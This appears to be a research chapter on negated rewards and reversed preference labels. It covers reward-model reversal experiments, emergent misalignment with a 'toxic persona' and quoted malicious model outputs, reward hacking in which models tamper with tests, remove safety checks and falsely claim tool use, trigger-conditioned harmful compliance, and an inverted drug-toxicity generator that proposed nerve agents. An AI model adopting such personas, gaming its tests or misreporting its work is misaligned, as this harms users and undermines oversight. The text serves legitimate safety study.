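Gibberish ranks highest when the score is negated, but it still ranks lowest when the model is retrained on swapped labels. The retrained model scores fluent text higher only because it already did so before retraining. A reward model trained from scratch on the same pairs would learn nothing about fluency and could give gibberish any score.

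*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* makes the same point about Hausa, a West African language. The 2026 study used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO cut one model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 40.5 to 11 percent, but it gave the model no incentive to write fluent Hausa, because the loss compares two answers without measuring their absolute quality.

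The effect on text outside the pairs is harder to predict. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes language models trained with DPO on pairs of refusals, with one refusal in each pair marked as preferred. Afterwards the models complied with some of the dangerous requests they had previously refused. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers that appeared in neither half of the pair.

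Labels can also be partly wrong, whereas a sign is either right or wrong. If raters prefer A to B with probability P, and someone swaps a random share q of the labels, the new probability P′ satisfies

P′ − ½ = (1 − 2q) · (P − ½)

Swapping 10 percent of the labels turns a 90 percent preference into an 82 percent one. Swapping half removes the preference, and the ranking reverses only when more than half are swapped.

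Some reward models can be reversed without retraining. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) introduced one that infers which preference to apply from example comparisons in its prompt. Given reversed examples, it preferred the more harmful or dishonest answer in up to 89 percent of test pairs. When only some of the examples were reversed, the share of reversed choices on moral dilemmas stayed, on average, within about 8 percentage points of the share of reversed examples. Ordinary reward models can't be reversed this way because their preferences are fixed after training.

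### A thousand reversed pairs

The formula for random swaps doesn't cover a small set of reversed pairs that all concern one subject. Puri and Prakash tested that case on two public 8-billion-parameter reward models already trained on 26 million curated comparisons. One is based on Llama and the other on Alibaba's Qwen.

Puri and Prakash had a language model write 1,000 medical questions, each with one sound and one harmful answer, and did the same for personal finance. In one medical example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure during a fever. Both answers identify the likely cause, but the sound one says a doctor must see the child that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department. The harmful answers are calm and coherent, and about half of them do harm by discouraging the user from doing something necessary.

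Several precautions kept the reward models from learning a shortcut. The users' questions stated no belief or plan, so a harmful answer could not score higher by agreeing with the user. The two answers in each pair were similar in length and in how often they hedged. For testing, a different language model wrote 799 new pairs in eight fields, so a retrained model could not succeed by recognizing the first model's style.

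Puri and Prakash also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as chosen. This kind of politeness had barely affected the original Llama-based model's scores. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each retrained version of that model scored the harmful answer higher. The original model did so in none of the pairs.

| Field of the test pairs | Politeness control | Trained on reversed medical pairs | Trained on reversed financial pairs |
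| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Career | 9 | 86 | 98 |
| Finance | 3 | 83 | 100 |
| Home safety | 11 | 100 | 100 |
| Law | 13 | 97 | 100 |
| Medicine | 22 | 99 | 97 |
| Relationships | 2 | 55 | 90 |
| Sports | 10 | 95 | 98 |
| Computer security | 6 | 86 | 98 |
| All | 9.5 | 87.6 | 97.6 |

The paper elsewhere gives 95.5 percent as the overall figure for the financial version, but the results for the eight fields average 97.6 percent. The Qwen-based model reached 91.5 percent after medical training and 95.7 percent after financial training.

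These runs trained only a small set of added weights. When Puri and Prakash retrained all the weights of the Llama-based model on the medical pairs, the figure rose to 92.6 percent, but the control's also rose, to 19.4 percent. The control was imperfect because its politer answers were longer, hedged more and left out specifics, and the harmful answers in the test also tended to be reassuring and to hedge more.

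### A weak reversal

The percentages reflect only which answer scored higher, not by how much. In the original Llama-based model, harmful advice scored 37 points below sound advice on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its chance of being preferred was about one in ten quadrillion. Negating the score would have put harmful advice 37 points ahead. Swapping the labels put it ahead by only 2.6 points after medical training and 3.6 after financial training, which correspond to 93 and 97 percent chances of being preferred.

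The reversal stopped there because the training loss barely changes the model once the chosen answer leads by about five points. On test pairs from the field used in training, harmful answers led by about 5.4 points.

The size of the lead would matter to a policy trained under a KL penalty, because its training depends on the gap in scores divided by β. A policy trained on the retrained model would need a β ten to fourteen times smaller to favor harmful advice as strongly as one trained on the negated original. Rescaling the scores to a standard spread, as OpenAI did for GPT-2, would make up part of the difference, because retraining also reduced the spread of the model's scores on other subjects to between a sixth and a third of what it had been.

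The reversal was also narrower than the results on advice suggest. Puri and Prakash wrote 800 more pairs for eight open-ended questions that other researchers use to look for malicious behavior in chatbots. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 17 percent of these pairs after medical training and 37 percent after financial training. The Qwen-based model reached 51 percent after financial training. The reversal seems to have carried over best to questions that resembled requests for personal advice. After financial training, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 90 percent of pairs for a question about the user's husband and 68 percent for one about making a quick buck, but only 3 percent for one about historical figures. After medical training, it never preferred the harmful answer to the question about historical figures.

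On the safety portion of the general benchmark, where the reward model picks the best of four answers, the original Llama-based model was right 96.3 percent of the time. The financial version scored 89.8 percent and the medical version 85.3 percent. An exact negation of the original model would have scored at most 3.7 percent. Puri and Prakash conclude that the retrained models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm.

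### How the ranking turned over

A reward model of this kind reads a whole answer, condenses it into a list of about 4,000 numbers at the last token, and compares that list with a fixed list of weights. Both lists can be treated as arrows in a space with that many dimensions:

r = |w| · |h| · cos α

Here h is the arrow for the answer, w is the arrow for the weights, and α is the angle between them. An angle below 90 degrees gives a positive score and an angle above 90 degrees a negative one. Retraining hardly changed w or the length of h, so the angles account for nearly all the change in the scores. The average scores below follow from the angles and lengths that Puri and Prakash report for the Llama-based model:

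| Version | Angle, sound advice | Angle, harmful advice | Score, sound advice | Score, harmful advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Reversed medical pairs | 90.0° | 89.0° | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Reversed financial pairs | 90.3° | 88.9° | −0.8 | 2.8 |

Most of the change came from sound advice, which lost about 30 points, while harmful advice gained only about 10. The control lost nearly as much on sound advice, though its training data contained no harmful answers, so the drop doesn't depend on them. Relative to the control, the reversed labels moved the gap between harmful and sound advice by only about six points, which was enough to change its sign.

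Puri and Prakash therefore describe two processes. In the first, which they call compression, the arrows for sound and harmful answers move from 28 degrees apart to about 4. This also happened in the control. In the second, which happened only with reversed labels, the arrows for harmful answers then rotate past those for sound answers, toward the weights. After 10 of the 63 training steps, most of the compression had taken place, but the model still preferred harmful advice in only 3 to 8 percent of pairs.

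The control shows that not all narrow retraining reverses a reward model's judgment of harm, and that compression alone doesn't cause the reversal. It doesn't show whether a reversal could happen without compression. Puri and Prakash propose to test this by penalizing any loss of the original gap.

The training recipe may have caused some of the compression, because it included a small penalty for scores far from zero. This penalty is usually 0.01 times the square of the sum of a pair's two scores. Two sound answers scoring 30 each would add 36 to the loss, while ranking them in the wrong order by one point would add only 1.3. The control was trained only on pairs of sound answers, so the penalty could have lowered their scores much more strongly than the labels did. A run without the penalty would show whether it did.

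The retrained network probably still distinguishes good advice from bad. When Puri and Prakash averaged the network's internal numbers over the whole answer instead of taking them at the last token, sound and harmful answers were still 22 degrees apart, compared with 29 in the original network. Retraining mainly changed the final summary from which the model computes the score.

### The same pairs in a language model

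Puri and Prakash used the same 1,000 pairs to train the chat models from which the two reward models had been built. One version learned to imitate the harmful answers, and another trained on the full pairs with DPO. A chat model doesn't give scores, so they checked whether it assigned the harmful answer a higher average log-probability per token than the sound one. The ranges cover medical and financial training:

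| Base model | Before training | Imitation | DPO | Reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 25% | 54–56% | 67–71% | 88–98% |
| Qwen | 23% | 46–47% | 30–31% | 92–96% |

Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable to reversal than language models. The reward models did change more, since they started at zero. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO, whose loss measures how far the two answers' probabilities have moved from the starting model. A model can reduce that loss by making a harmful answer more probable than before, even if the sound answer remains the more probable of the two, and the test would still count that as a preference for the sound answer.

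The Llama chat model trained with DPO also shows that compression isn't needed for a reversal in a language model. The angle between its internal representations of sound and harmful answers grew from 19 degrees to more than 50 as its preference shifted toward the harmful ones.

When the chat models wrote their own answers to the open-ended questions, between 1.2 and 8 percent of the imitators' answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, but none of the DPO models' 800 answers were. It is therefore much easier to get a model to rank a harmful answer above a sound one than to get it to write a harmful answer.

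Nobody has yet shown what a policy trained against one of these reversed reward models would write. It would most likely write calm, fluent, harmful advice, since the retrained models rank such text above sound advice and still do well on most other tests. That advice would be closer to what people would judge worst on reflection than GPT-2's explicit text was. But the test pairs came from language models and covered one style of harm, both reward models came from the same developer, and nearly every result rests on a single run. A policy would also write text unlike any of the test pairs, and its training could exploit errors in the reward model that those pairs don't reveal.

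### Image generators trained on reversed preferences

In *Diffusion-NPO*, Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained versions of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to make pictures that people would like less. They negated the reward model's output in training methods that used one, and swapped the preferred and rejected pictures in methods that used pairs. They treat the two changes as essentially the same.

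The reversed model serves as something to steer away from. An image generator of this type starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using a prediction of what the noise is. The usual guidance method combines two predictions:

final prediction = (ω + 1) · main prediction − ω · second prediction

With ω = 7, the program takes eight times the main prediction and subtracts seven times the second. This is the same as starting at the main prediction and moving away from the second by seven times their difference. Using the reversed model for the second prediction therefore pushes the picture away from what people dislike.

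Wang and colleagues print many pictures made with this method but no gallery of what the reversed model draws by itself, so readers have to infer what those pictures look like from what improves when the generator is steered away from them. Fifteen volunteers compared pictures made with and without the reversed model. Using it improved fine detail the most, followed by color and lighting, with some improvement in composition. The reversed model's own pictures presumably have smudged detail, poor lighting and weak structure.

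Blurring the pictures that served as bad examples made the method work slightly better, which fits this inference. Pairing pictures with the wrong captions made it work worse. The reversed model also can't differ too much from the main one, or the combined result becomes blurred or unnatural. Wang and colleagues therefore mix some of the ordinary preference training back into the reversed model.

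*Self-NPO* (2025) obtains similar benefits without human preferences. It argues that people mostly dislike blurry details and structural errors, so making a generator worse is roughly equivalent to training it on reversed preferences. It therefore trains generators on their own deliberately degraded output. With a larger version of Stable Diffusion, this matched the reversed-preference method on one automatic measure of human preference and beat it on a measure of aesthetics, but achieved only about a fifth of its improvement on another preference measure. Much, but not all, of what an image generator learns from reversed preferences thus seems to be how to make images badly.

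Image reward models also tend to give low scores to unconventional pictures, including gloomy ones. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on pictures that users might want to be ugly, dim or sad in *Position*, a paper on how preference training narrows artistic expression. One widely used model gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.2 points, while polished AI-generated pictures typically get 10 to 15. For a prompt that asked for a badly lit, noisy picture, the same model gave 0.2 points to a picture that fit the request and 11.6 to a conventional one that didn't. Negating such a score would favor murky, distorted or unhappy pictures, whether or not they showed anything harmful.

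Reversing the advice pairs left the reward model's other standards mostly intact, while reversing picture pairs damages picture quality. Puri and Prakash matched their answers so that they differed in little except the soundness of the advice. Two pictures made from the same prompt differ mainly in quality, so swapping their labels trains the generator to make worse pictures. The rejected picture may still be quite good, since it was only judged worse than one other picture. *CHATS* (2025) trains a second image model on rejected pictures and, by default, blends some of that model's output into the final picture for the useful patterns it contains.

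## Whether training on inverted judgments makes a model broadly malicious

An image generator trained on reversed preference pairs mostly learned to draw badly. A language model can also score low by writing like a liar, a bully or a villain. If training on a negated reward makes the model adopt such a character in general, it may do kinds of harm that no rater penalized.

The formula for the optimal policy rules out spillover from one response to another, because it raises or lowers each response's probability according to that response's own score. But a neural network produces all its answers with the same weights, so training that makes one kind of answer more likely also changes others.

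In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 answers to coding requests, all with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI credit them with discovering this effect, which is called emergent misalignment.

### Why bad answers might imply a bad character

Suppose a language model has learned to write as three characters and picks one at random for each conversation. Training then rewards wrong advice about cars.

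| Character | Starting share | Chance of wrong car advice | Chance of a good answer elsewhere | Share after five wrong car answers | Share after five good answers elsewhere as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful assistant | 99.9% | 1% | 99% | under 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Villain | 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 99.9% | 1% |
| Crank who is wrong only about cars | 0.0001% | 90% | 99% | 0.1% | 99% |

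The last two columns come from treating each rewarded answer as evidence about which character is writing, an approach based loosely on Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of the KL penalty. The calculation multiplies each character's share by its chance of giving each answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. The crank is as likely as the villain to give the wrong car advice, but it started out a thousand times rarer. More wrong car advice doesn't narrow that gap, but good answers on other subjects close it because the villain seldom gives them.

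No real network contains such a list, but the example suggests that harm should spread beyond the trained task unless training also rewards good behavior elsewhere. A general reward model with a flipped sign would penalize good answers on every subject, so the reward would not discourage writing as the villain. The KL penalty wouldn't discourage it much either. Always writing as a character with a starting share of 0.1 percent adds at most 6.9 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.7 points of reward at β = 0.1.

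### Rewarding wrong answers

Most experiments on emergent misalignment train a model to imitate bad answers. Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which is closer to maximizing a negated reward. They used two versions of o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One version had ordinary safety training, and the other was trained in a similar way but without any safety data. Before the experiment, neither version gave any malicious answers on the main test.

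The training prompts covered code, health, law and car maintenance. Another OpenAI model, o1, graded the answers and was instructed to reward inaccurate advice or vulnerable code. In control runs, the grader rewarded accurate advice and secure code.

To test whether the harm spread, the researchers gave the model 44 prompts, such as "hey I feel bored" and a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, so a wish for more power did not count by itself.

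Policies rewarded for wrong answers became more malicious as training went on, while the controls never did. The effect was substantially stronger in the version without safety training. In the one failed run, the safety-trained model that was supposed to learn bad health advice never achieved a high reward or gave a malicious answer.

Answers also became less coherent late in training. The researchers therefore reported the last saved version of each policy in which at most 5 percent of answers were garbled or off topic, and at most 15 percent were garbled, off topic, absurd or refusals. That makes sense for a study of malice, since a garbled answer has no clear intent. But a training run with a sign error has no such stopping rule, and the GPT-2 run continued to the end of training. A policy trained that long might become malicious for a while and then end up writing nonsense.

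Safety training had a protective effect only in reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained GPT-4o by imitation, versions with and without safety training became about equally malicious. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. This is somewhat worrying for sign errors because preference training is one of the stages at which developers make a model safe, so a flipped sign there could affect a model that has had little safety training.

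The most direct sign of a changed character is in the written reasoning. Before training, o3-mini often noted that it was answering as ChatGPT. After the version without safety training had learned to write insecure code, the researchers asked for its thoughts on women and men. Its reasoning called for "a bad boy persona", and it answered that men are built for dominance and women prefer to let them lead. Other reasoning mentioned "AntiGPT" and "DAN", a character from well-known prompts for getting around safety rules. Models rewarded for wrong advice mentioned such characters on many more questions than models rewarded for correct advice. But even those models mentioned them only some of the time, and a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer.

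### A character that was already there

In the imitation experiments, the bad answers came from another language model that had been told to get things wrong. Thousands of such answers could carry traces of that instruction, and a model trained on them might simply copy the attitude. In reinforcement learning, a grader returns only one number per answer. A whole number from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits of information, while a 200-word answer carries hundreds. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad malice is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

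That argument is suggestive, but a long training run involves many thousands of grades, which together could carry a lot of information. Looking inside the network gives better evidence. A language model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks this list down into a few recurring patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. The researchers trained one with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o as it was before any chat training, so the dictionary describes what the model had learned from ordinary text.

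They then ran the 44 test questions through the chat version of GPT-4o before and after training it to imitate bad answers, and looked for features that had become more active. They tested the top 1,000 with steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's pattern to the model's internal state while it writes. Adding any one of ten features made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

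The strongest is the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters in ordinary text and on chat prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. In the main set of experiments, the increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

The researchers also tested why training would strengthen this feature. They steered the original model toward it, without any training, and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. So strengthening the feature directly lowers the training loss on bad answers, much as each wrong answer about cars makes the villain more likely in the invented example.

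These feature experiments used models trained by imitation. The evidence of a persona in the policies trained by reinforcement learning comes mainly from their written reasoning.

The finding carries over to other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Steering with about a fifth of the features they selected could produce malicious answers. The strongest feature, in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, raised the share of malicious answers to 62 percent, compared with at most 35 percent after training on bad advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect in the three models where the researchers report this check, so steering in an arbitrary direction isn't enough.

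### A stock villain

The answers in these experiments sound like fiction. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting first. When steered toward the toxic persona, GPT-4o wrote that it wished for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Wang and colleagues describe its style as that of "a comically evil character". One of the steered Gemma models wrote that it wanted "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

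To find the kind of text such features might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. Many were descriptions of villains, including pages from fan sites, along with stories of domination and cynical opinion posts. The models' training data is secret, so the search shows only what kind of text matches the features. Still, the results fit the impression that the model is playing a familiar role.

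A policy that plays a villain writes what such a character would plausibly say rather than searching for the worst outcome, and villains in stories announce their plans. Someone who asks how to make money and reads "Rob a bank" is in little danger, but a parent who reads that a small child's first seizure needs no urgent care might act on it. Steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona increased its recommendations of illegal acts but not its factual errors, which suggests that openly villainous advice and subtly false advice are partly separate behaviors.

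The tests give too much weight to theatrical malice. Asking a model what it would do as ruler of the world invites a speech about tyranny, and the graders were told to look for open malice. A policy that gave calm, lethal advice with no sign of ill will could do well on such a test.

The training data also affects the style of the misaligned answers. For each domain, Wang and colleagues prepared a set of obviously wrong answers and a set of subtly wrong ones. When the question is about nosebleeds after a sauna, the obviously wrong answer is to spend more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one is to take a daily aspirin beforehand. The aspirin answer comes with a plausible explanation, but aspirin makes bleeding worse. Models trained on the subtle errors were slightly more misaligned on average than those trained on the obvious ones, but were less likely to recommend crimes or give absurd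 answers.

Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the researchers replaced absurd answers with new samples. Another possible reason is that a cartoonish mistake could be meant as a joke as easily as to cause harm, while a careful and dangerous one has fewer innocent explanations. The features give some support for this, since obviously wrong data strengthened features for sarcasm and subtly wrong data strengthened one for understatement.

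If that is right, negating a more accurate reward model would be worse for a second reason. Training on the subtle harm it detects would be at least as likely to produce a malicious character as training on crude errors, and that character would extend the harm to subjects the reward model scores inaccurately. The severity on those subjects would depend on what the character tends to say, because the score doesn't guide the search there.

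### When harm stays narrow

A model could in principle learn to give bad financial advice and nothing else. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that broad misalignment is much easier to reach than this narrow solution, judged by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised the rate to push the model out of whatever solution it had settled into. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the bad advice equally well, and apparent exceptions shrank as the researchers tested on more questions.

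Reinforcement learning can produce a narrow behavior if the reward favors one. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI reasoning model, to answer dangerous requests when they came in one particular format. On new requests in that format, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. It barely rose for the same kind of request in plain form, though it rose somewhat in one related format.

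The training made this outcome likely. Each harmful request also appeared in plain form, where the reward penalized compliance. In the invented example, this corresponds to the good answers on other subjects, which favor the crank over the villain. So the experiment shows that a model can confine a harmful behavior to one condition when the reward penalizes it elsewhere, but not that the behavior stays confined when the reward doesn't cover other conditions.

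The reward also differed from a negated one by favoring complete and useful answers in the chosen format. A policy can earn that reward by complying too readily, without being malicious, whereas Wang and colleagues' graders rewarded answers that would mislead the person asking. The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b fits this difference, since it often treated a dangerous request as a routine exercise.

Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow a written set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. These versions learned the harmful behavior more slowly but reached about the same rate by step 120. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules didn't apply, for example because the item in question was "just a small weapon". The model without this extra training did so in 34 percent of its harmful answers. This differs from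 adopting a villain's role because the model excuses the harm without rejecting its stated principles.

Some harm spread to simulated workplace tasks, where every version took harmful actions more often after the training and gpt-oss-20b also lied more. Openly malicious answers to general questions stayed near zero. These results come from one fairly small model, trained through a limited set of added weights.

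Mixing good answers into the training data also limits the spread. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in imitation training and found mild misalignment once 25 percent of health answers or 75 percent of code answers were bad. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5 percent, before any malicious answers appeared in the tests. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the malicious answers from a model that insecure code had made misaligned, and good health advice worked nearly as well.

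Developers who find a sign error might therefore remove the visible malice quickly, though returning to an earlier saved version would be safer. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, warn that after common remedies, emergent misalignment can remain and appear only when certain contexts trigger it. Experiments that find no spread may also have missed harm that appears only in contexts nobody tested.

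### Harm close to the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to the persona account. They argue that the harm spreads to questions that resemble the training data, as most learned behavior does, and that talk of an evil persona obscures this.

Researchers collected 822 real user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they recorded a model's internal state for each question and measured its distance from the average state for the training prompts. Then they trained the model on bad advice or insecure code and had another model rate how evil its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73, so answers to questions far from the training data were much less malicious. For models without the harmful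 training, the correlation was only −0.07. The −0.73 figure somewhat overstates the relation, because the researchers averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the network layer where the relation was strongest.

The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues kept the content but changed the format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into snippets of code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

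They also tested whether all misaligned models change in the same internal direction, as they might if they shared a single persona. Models trained on medical and on financial advice changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between models trained on medical advice and on insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more malicious. When the researchers simply instructed a model to be evil, distance from the training data made no difference.

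This counts against the idea that training replaces one character with another in every context. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which training makes the model able to adopt a villainous character and the question determines how strongly that character appears. Wang and colleagues had found that training on insecure code produced the most unusual pattern of misbehavior, even though it also activated the toxic persona.

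The two accounts lead to much the same prediction for sign errors, because developers train chatbots on prompts that cover most of what users ask. The accounts differ over unusual uses. If similarity to the training data controls how far the bad behavior spreads, a policy trained on a negated reward in ordinary conversation might still behave fairly well as a coding agent.

### Cheating without malice

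A policy can also learn bad behavior because the reward has a loophole, as when a programming task can be passed by tampering with its tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. As with a sign error, the reward favors something its designers would condemn.

Learning to cheat on programming tasks leads to broad malice much less reliably. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 percent of its programming tasks. It gave no malicious answers on the main test, but it more often claimed to have answered questions that needed tools it lacked, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its task. Khursheed and colleagues' model also learned to cheat on programming tasks, and its rate of openly malicious answers stayed near zero.

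Anthropic has reported strong emergent misalignment in models that learned to cheat in its own training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat but did not consistently become malicious. The model from the most misaligned run misbehaved in 14.8 percent of cases, averaged over six tests. About four-fifths of that average came from one test about framing a colleague, where the rate was 71 percent. On general questions like those in Wang and colleagues' test, the same model gave malicious answers 4.4 percent of the time.

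The KL penalty may affect whether cheating leads to broader misalignment. Golechha and colleagues saw less misalignment with a higher penalty coefficient (β), but a 32-billion-parameter model also cheated more often without mentioning it in its reasoning. They suspect that such a policy has memorized a trick, and that this explains the lower misalignment. If so, a strong penalty would keep a policy's text natural and might also keep its bad behavior from spreading to other tasks, but this is still a guess.

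However, Vetter and colleagues list work by Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) among the findings that emergent misalignment can arise from reinforcement learning even when the rewards seem harmless, so an obviously bad objective isn't always necessary.

The spread may be weaker partly because cheating on a test reveals little about a character's attitude to people. An impatient programmer or a student under pressure might do it. Deliberately giving someone bad medical advice is harder to explain without ill will. If this is right, a negated reward's effect on a policy's character depends on what kind of person would write the low-scoring text.

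### Prompted graders and human ratings

None of these experiments trained a policy to maximize the negative of a reward model built from human comparisons. Wang and colleagues' graders and most of Khursheed and colleagues' judges were language models following written instructions. In the cheating experiments, programs ran tests on the code.

The difference matters because a prompted grader can apply one clear standard, such as inaccuracy, to almost any readable answer, while preference scores combine many standards. Raters reject answers for being rude, evasive, too short, off topic or false, and a reward model adds its own errors, such as low scores for code fragments and the names of ethnic groups. A villain would fit some of these low scores, but a lazy or incompetent writer would fit others and would probably do less harm on other tasks. If raters judged only helpfulness, the lowest-scoring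 character might be one that refuses everything. The flipped GPT-2 run seems to have produced a writer of erotica, and nobody reported testing it on anything but continuing stories.

The nearest evidence from human ratings comes from imitation training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. Both sets made the models broadly misaligned, the downvoted answers more so. The effect of the upvoted answers suggests that some of the misalignment came from retraining in general, which can erode a model's earlier safety training.

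Other results with human-written text are weaker. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human data, including wrong answers to mathematics questions, malicious answers appeared only in versions that also gave incoherent ones. Versions that met the coherence limit gave malicious answers less than 1 percent of the time. Vetter and colleagues lightly cleaned up the villain-heavy web documents they had found and trained models on them. The most malicious of these models gave malicious answers 4.6 percent of the time, but it was incoherent about a third of the time. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote with the same documents as inspiration produced up to 11 percent malicious answers, with little incoherence.

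So human-written text seems to transmit a malicious character less easily than text from a language model does. This offers limited reassurance about sign errors, because in reinforcement learning the policy writes its own training text and people supply only the ratings.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply. They could negate a public reward model, train a policy to maximize the negated score on questions from one field, such as cooking, and then ask it about medicine, money and power. A second run could keep the correct sign for all other fields. If the first policy turned malicious outside cooking and the second didn't, the harm would be spreading for the reason the invented example suggests. If the first policy merely became curt or obscene everywhere, it would have adopted a broad but much less dangerous character.

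## Tests in which the true worst case is known

Even if researchers ran that test, people or other models would still have to judge how bad the policy's answers were. There is no objective measure of how bad a paragraph is, so nobody can check whether a search for low scores has found the worst one. Some other fields do have such a measure. For example, researchers can test how poisonous a substance is in a laboratory, or compute exactly how far a simulated robot has walked. They can then compare what an inverted search found with what it should have found.

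### An inverted toxicity score

In 2021, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, was preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons. The company designs drugs with a generator, a program that proposes molecules, scores them with predictive models and learns to propose ones that score higher. The score normally rewards predicted medical activity and penalizes predicted toxicity. For the talk, the researchers reversed the toxicity term and left the rest of the score unchanged.

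The generator produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included a known nerve agent, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than the nerve agent. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, recounts in the slides *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that this surprised the researchers because their training data had not included the nerve agents.

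The known weapons are the most important part of the result. Their toxicity was established long ago, independently of the company's predictor, so they are real hits. If preference models behaved the same way, maximizing the negative of one would produce the outputs people judge worst, even if no rater had ever seen anything so bad.

But the researchers had this nerve agent in mind from the start. In *The Dark Side of AI* (2024), Ekins reproduces the email that started the project, which proposed it as the example. Scientific American reports that the researchers asked for substances similar to it, though they didn't give the program its exact structure. In *AI in drug discovery* (2023), Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues describe the output as the nerve agent and tens of thousands of its analogs (close chemical variants). A search near a known poison should find poisons even if the inverted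 toxicity term contributes little, and no published comparison separates the two effects. Ekins also notes that the treaty banning chemical weapons already covers all the compounds, so the search did not discover a new class of danger.

The claim that some new molecules would be deadlier than the nerve agent rests entirely on the predictor. Nobody made or tested them, and a search for extreme scores favors candidates that the predictor overrates. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) quotes the chemical engineer Connor Coley, who said that such predictions are only predictions and that the concern "should not be overblown". *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a generator, but not that the resulting molecules are toxic.

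A predictor of something physical can also give its most extreme scores to nonsense. *Interpretable detection of novel human viruses from genome sequencing data* describes neural networks that estimate whether genetic material comes from a virus that infects humans. The sequences with the highest possible scores were meaningless repeats. They resembled the scraps of code that Christian and colleagues found at the low end of a reward model. The drug generator had learned from real molecules, and the researchers steered it toward a real weapon, so its search was much less likely to end in nonsense.

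The toxicity predictor was also trained on better data about bad outcomes than a preference model is. The data came from measurements in animals, which put substances on an absolute scale, and the substances included poisonous ones. Comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers provide no such scale and include few terrible answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about inverting a harm classifier trained on good data than about inverting a preference model.

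Critics doubted that the candidates mattered in practice. In *A different shade of grey* (2022), the computational scientist Chris von Csefalvay agreed that anyone in the field could invert a toxicity score, but thought virtually all the resulting molecules were probably useless as weapons. Predicted toxicity is only one of the properties that determine how much harm a substance could do, and the model covers only a narrow part of toxicity. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly failed to make theoretical possibilities work in practice. But Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

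The company's researchers became uncomfortable and stopped before narrowing down the list. They published their account in 2022 as a warning, and Urbina and colleagues later compared themselves to earlier scientists who had developed powerful technologies without understanding how others might misuse them. Ekins has since grown more doubtful. The slides raise the questions of whether the account should have been published and whether such work should be done at all, and include a call for researchers to weigh the benefits and risks before they start.

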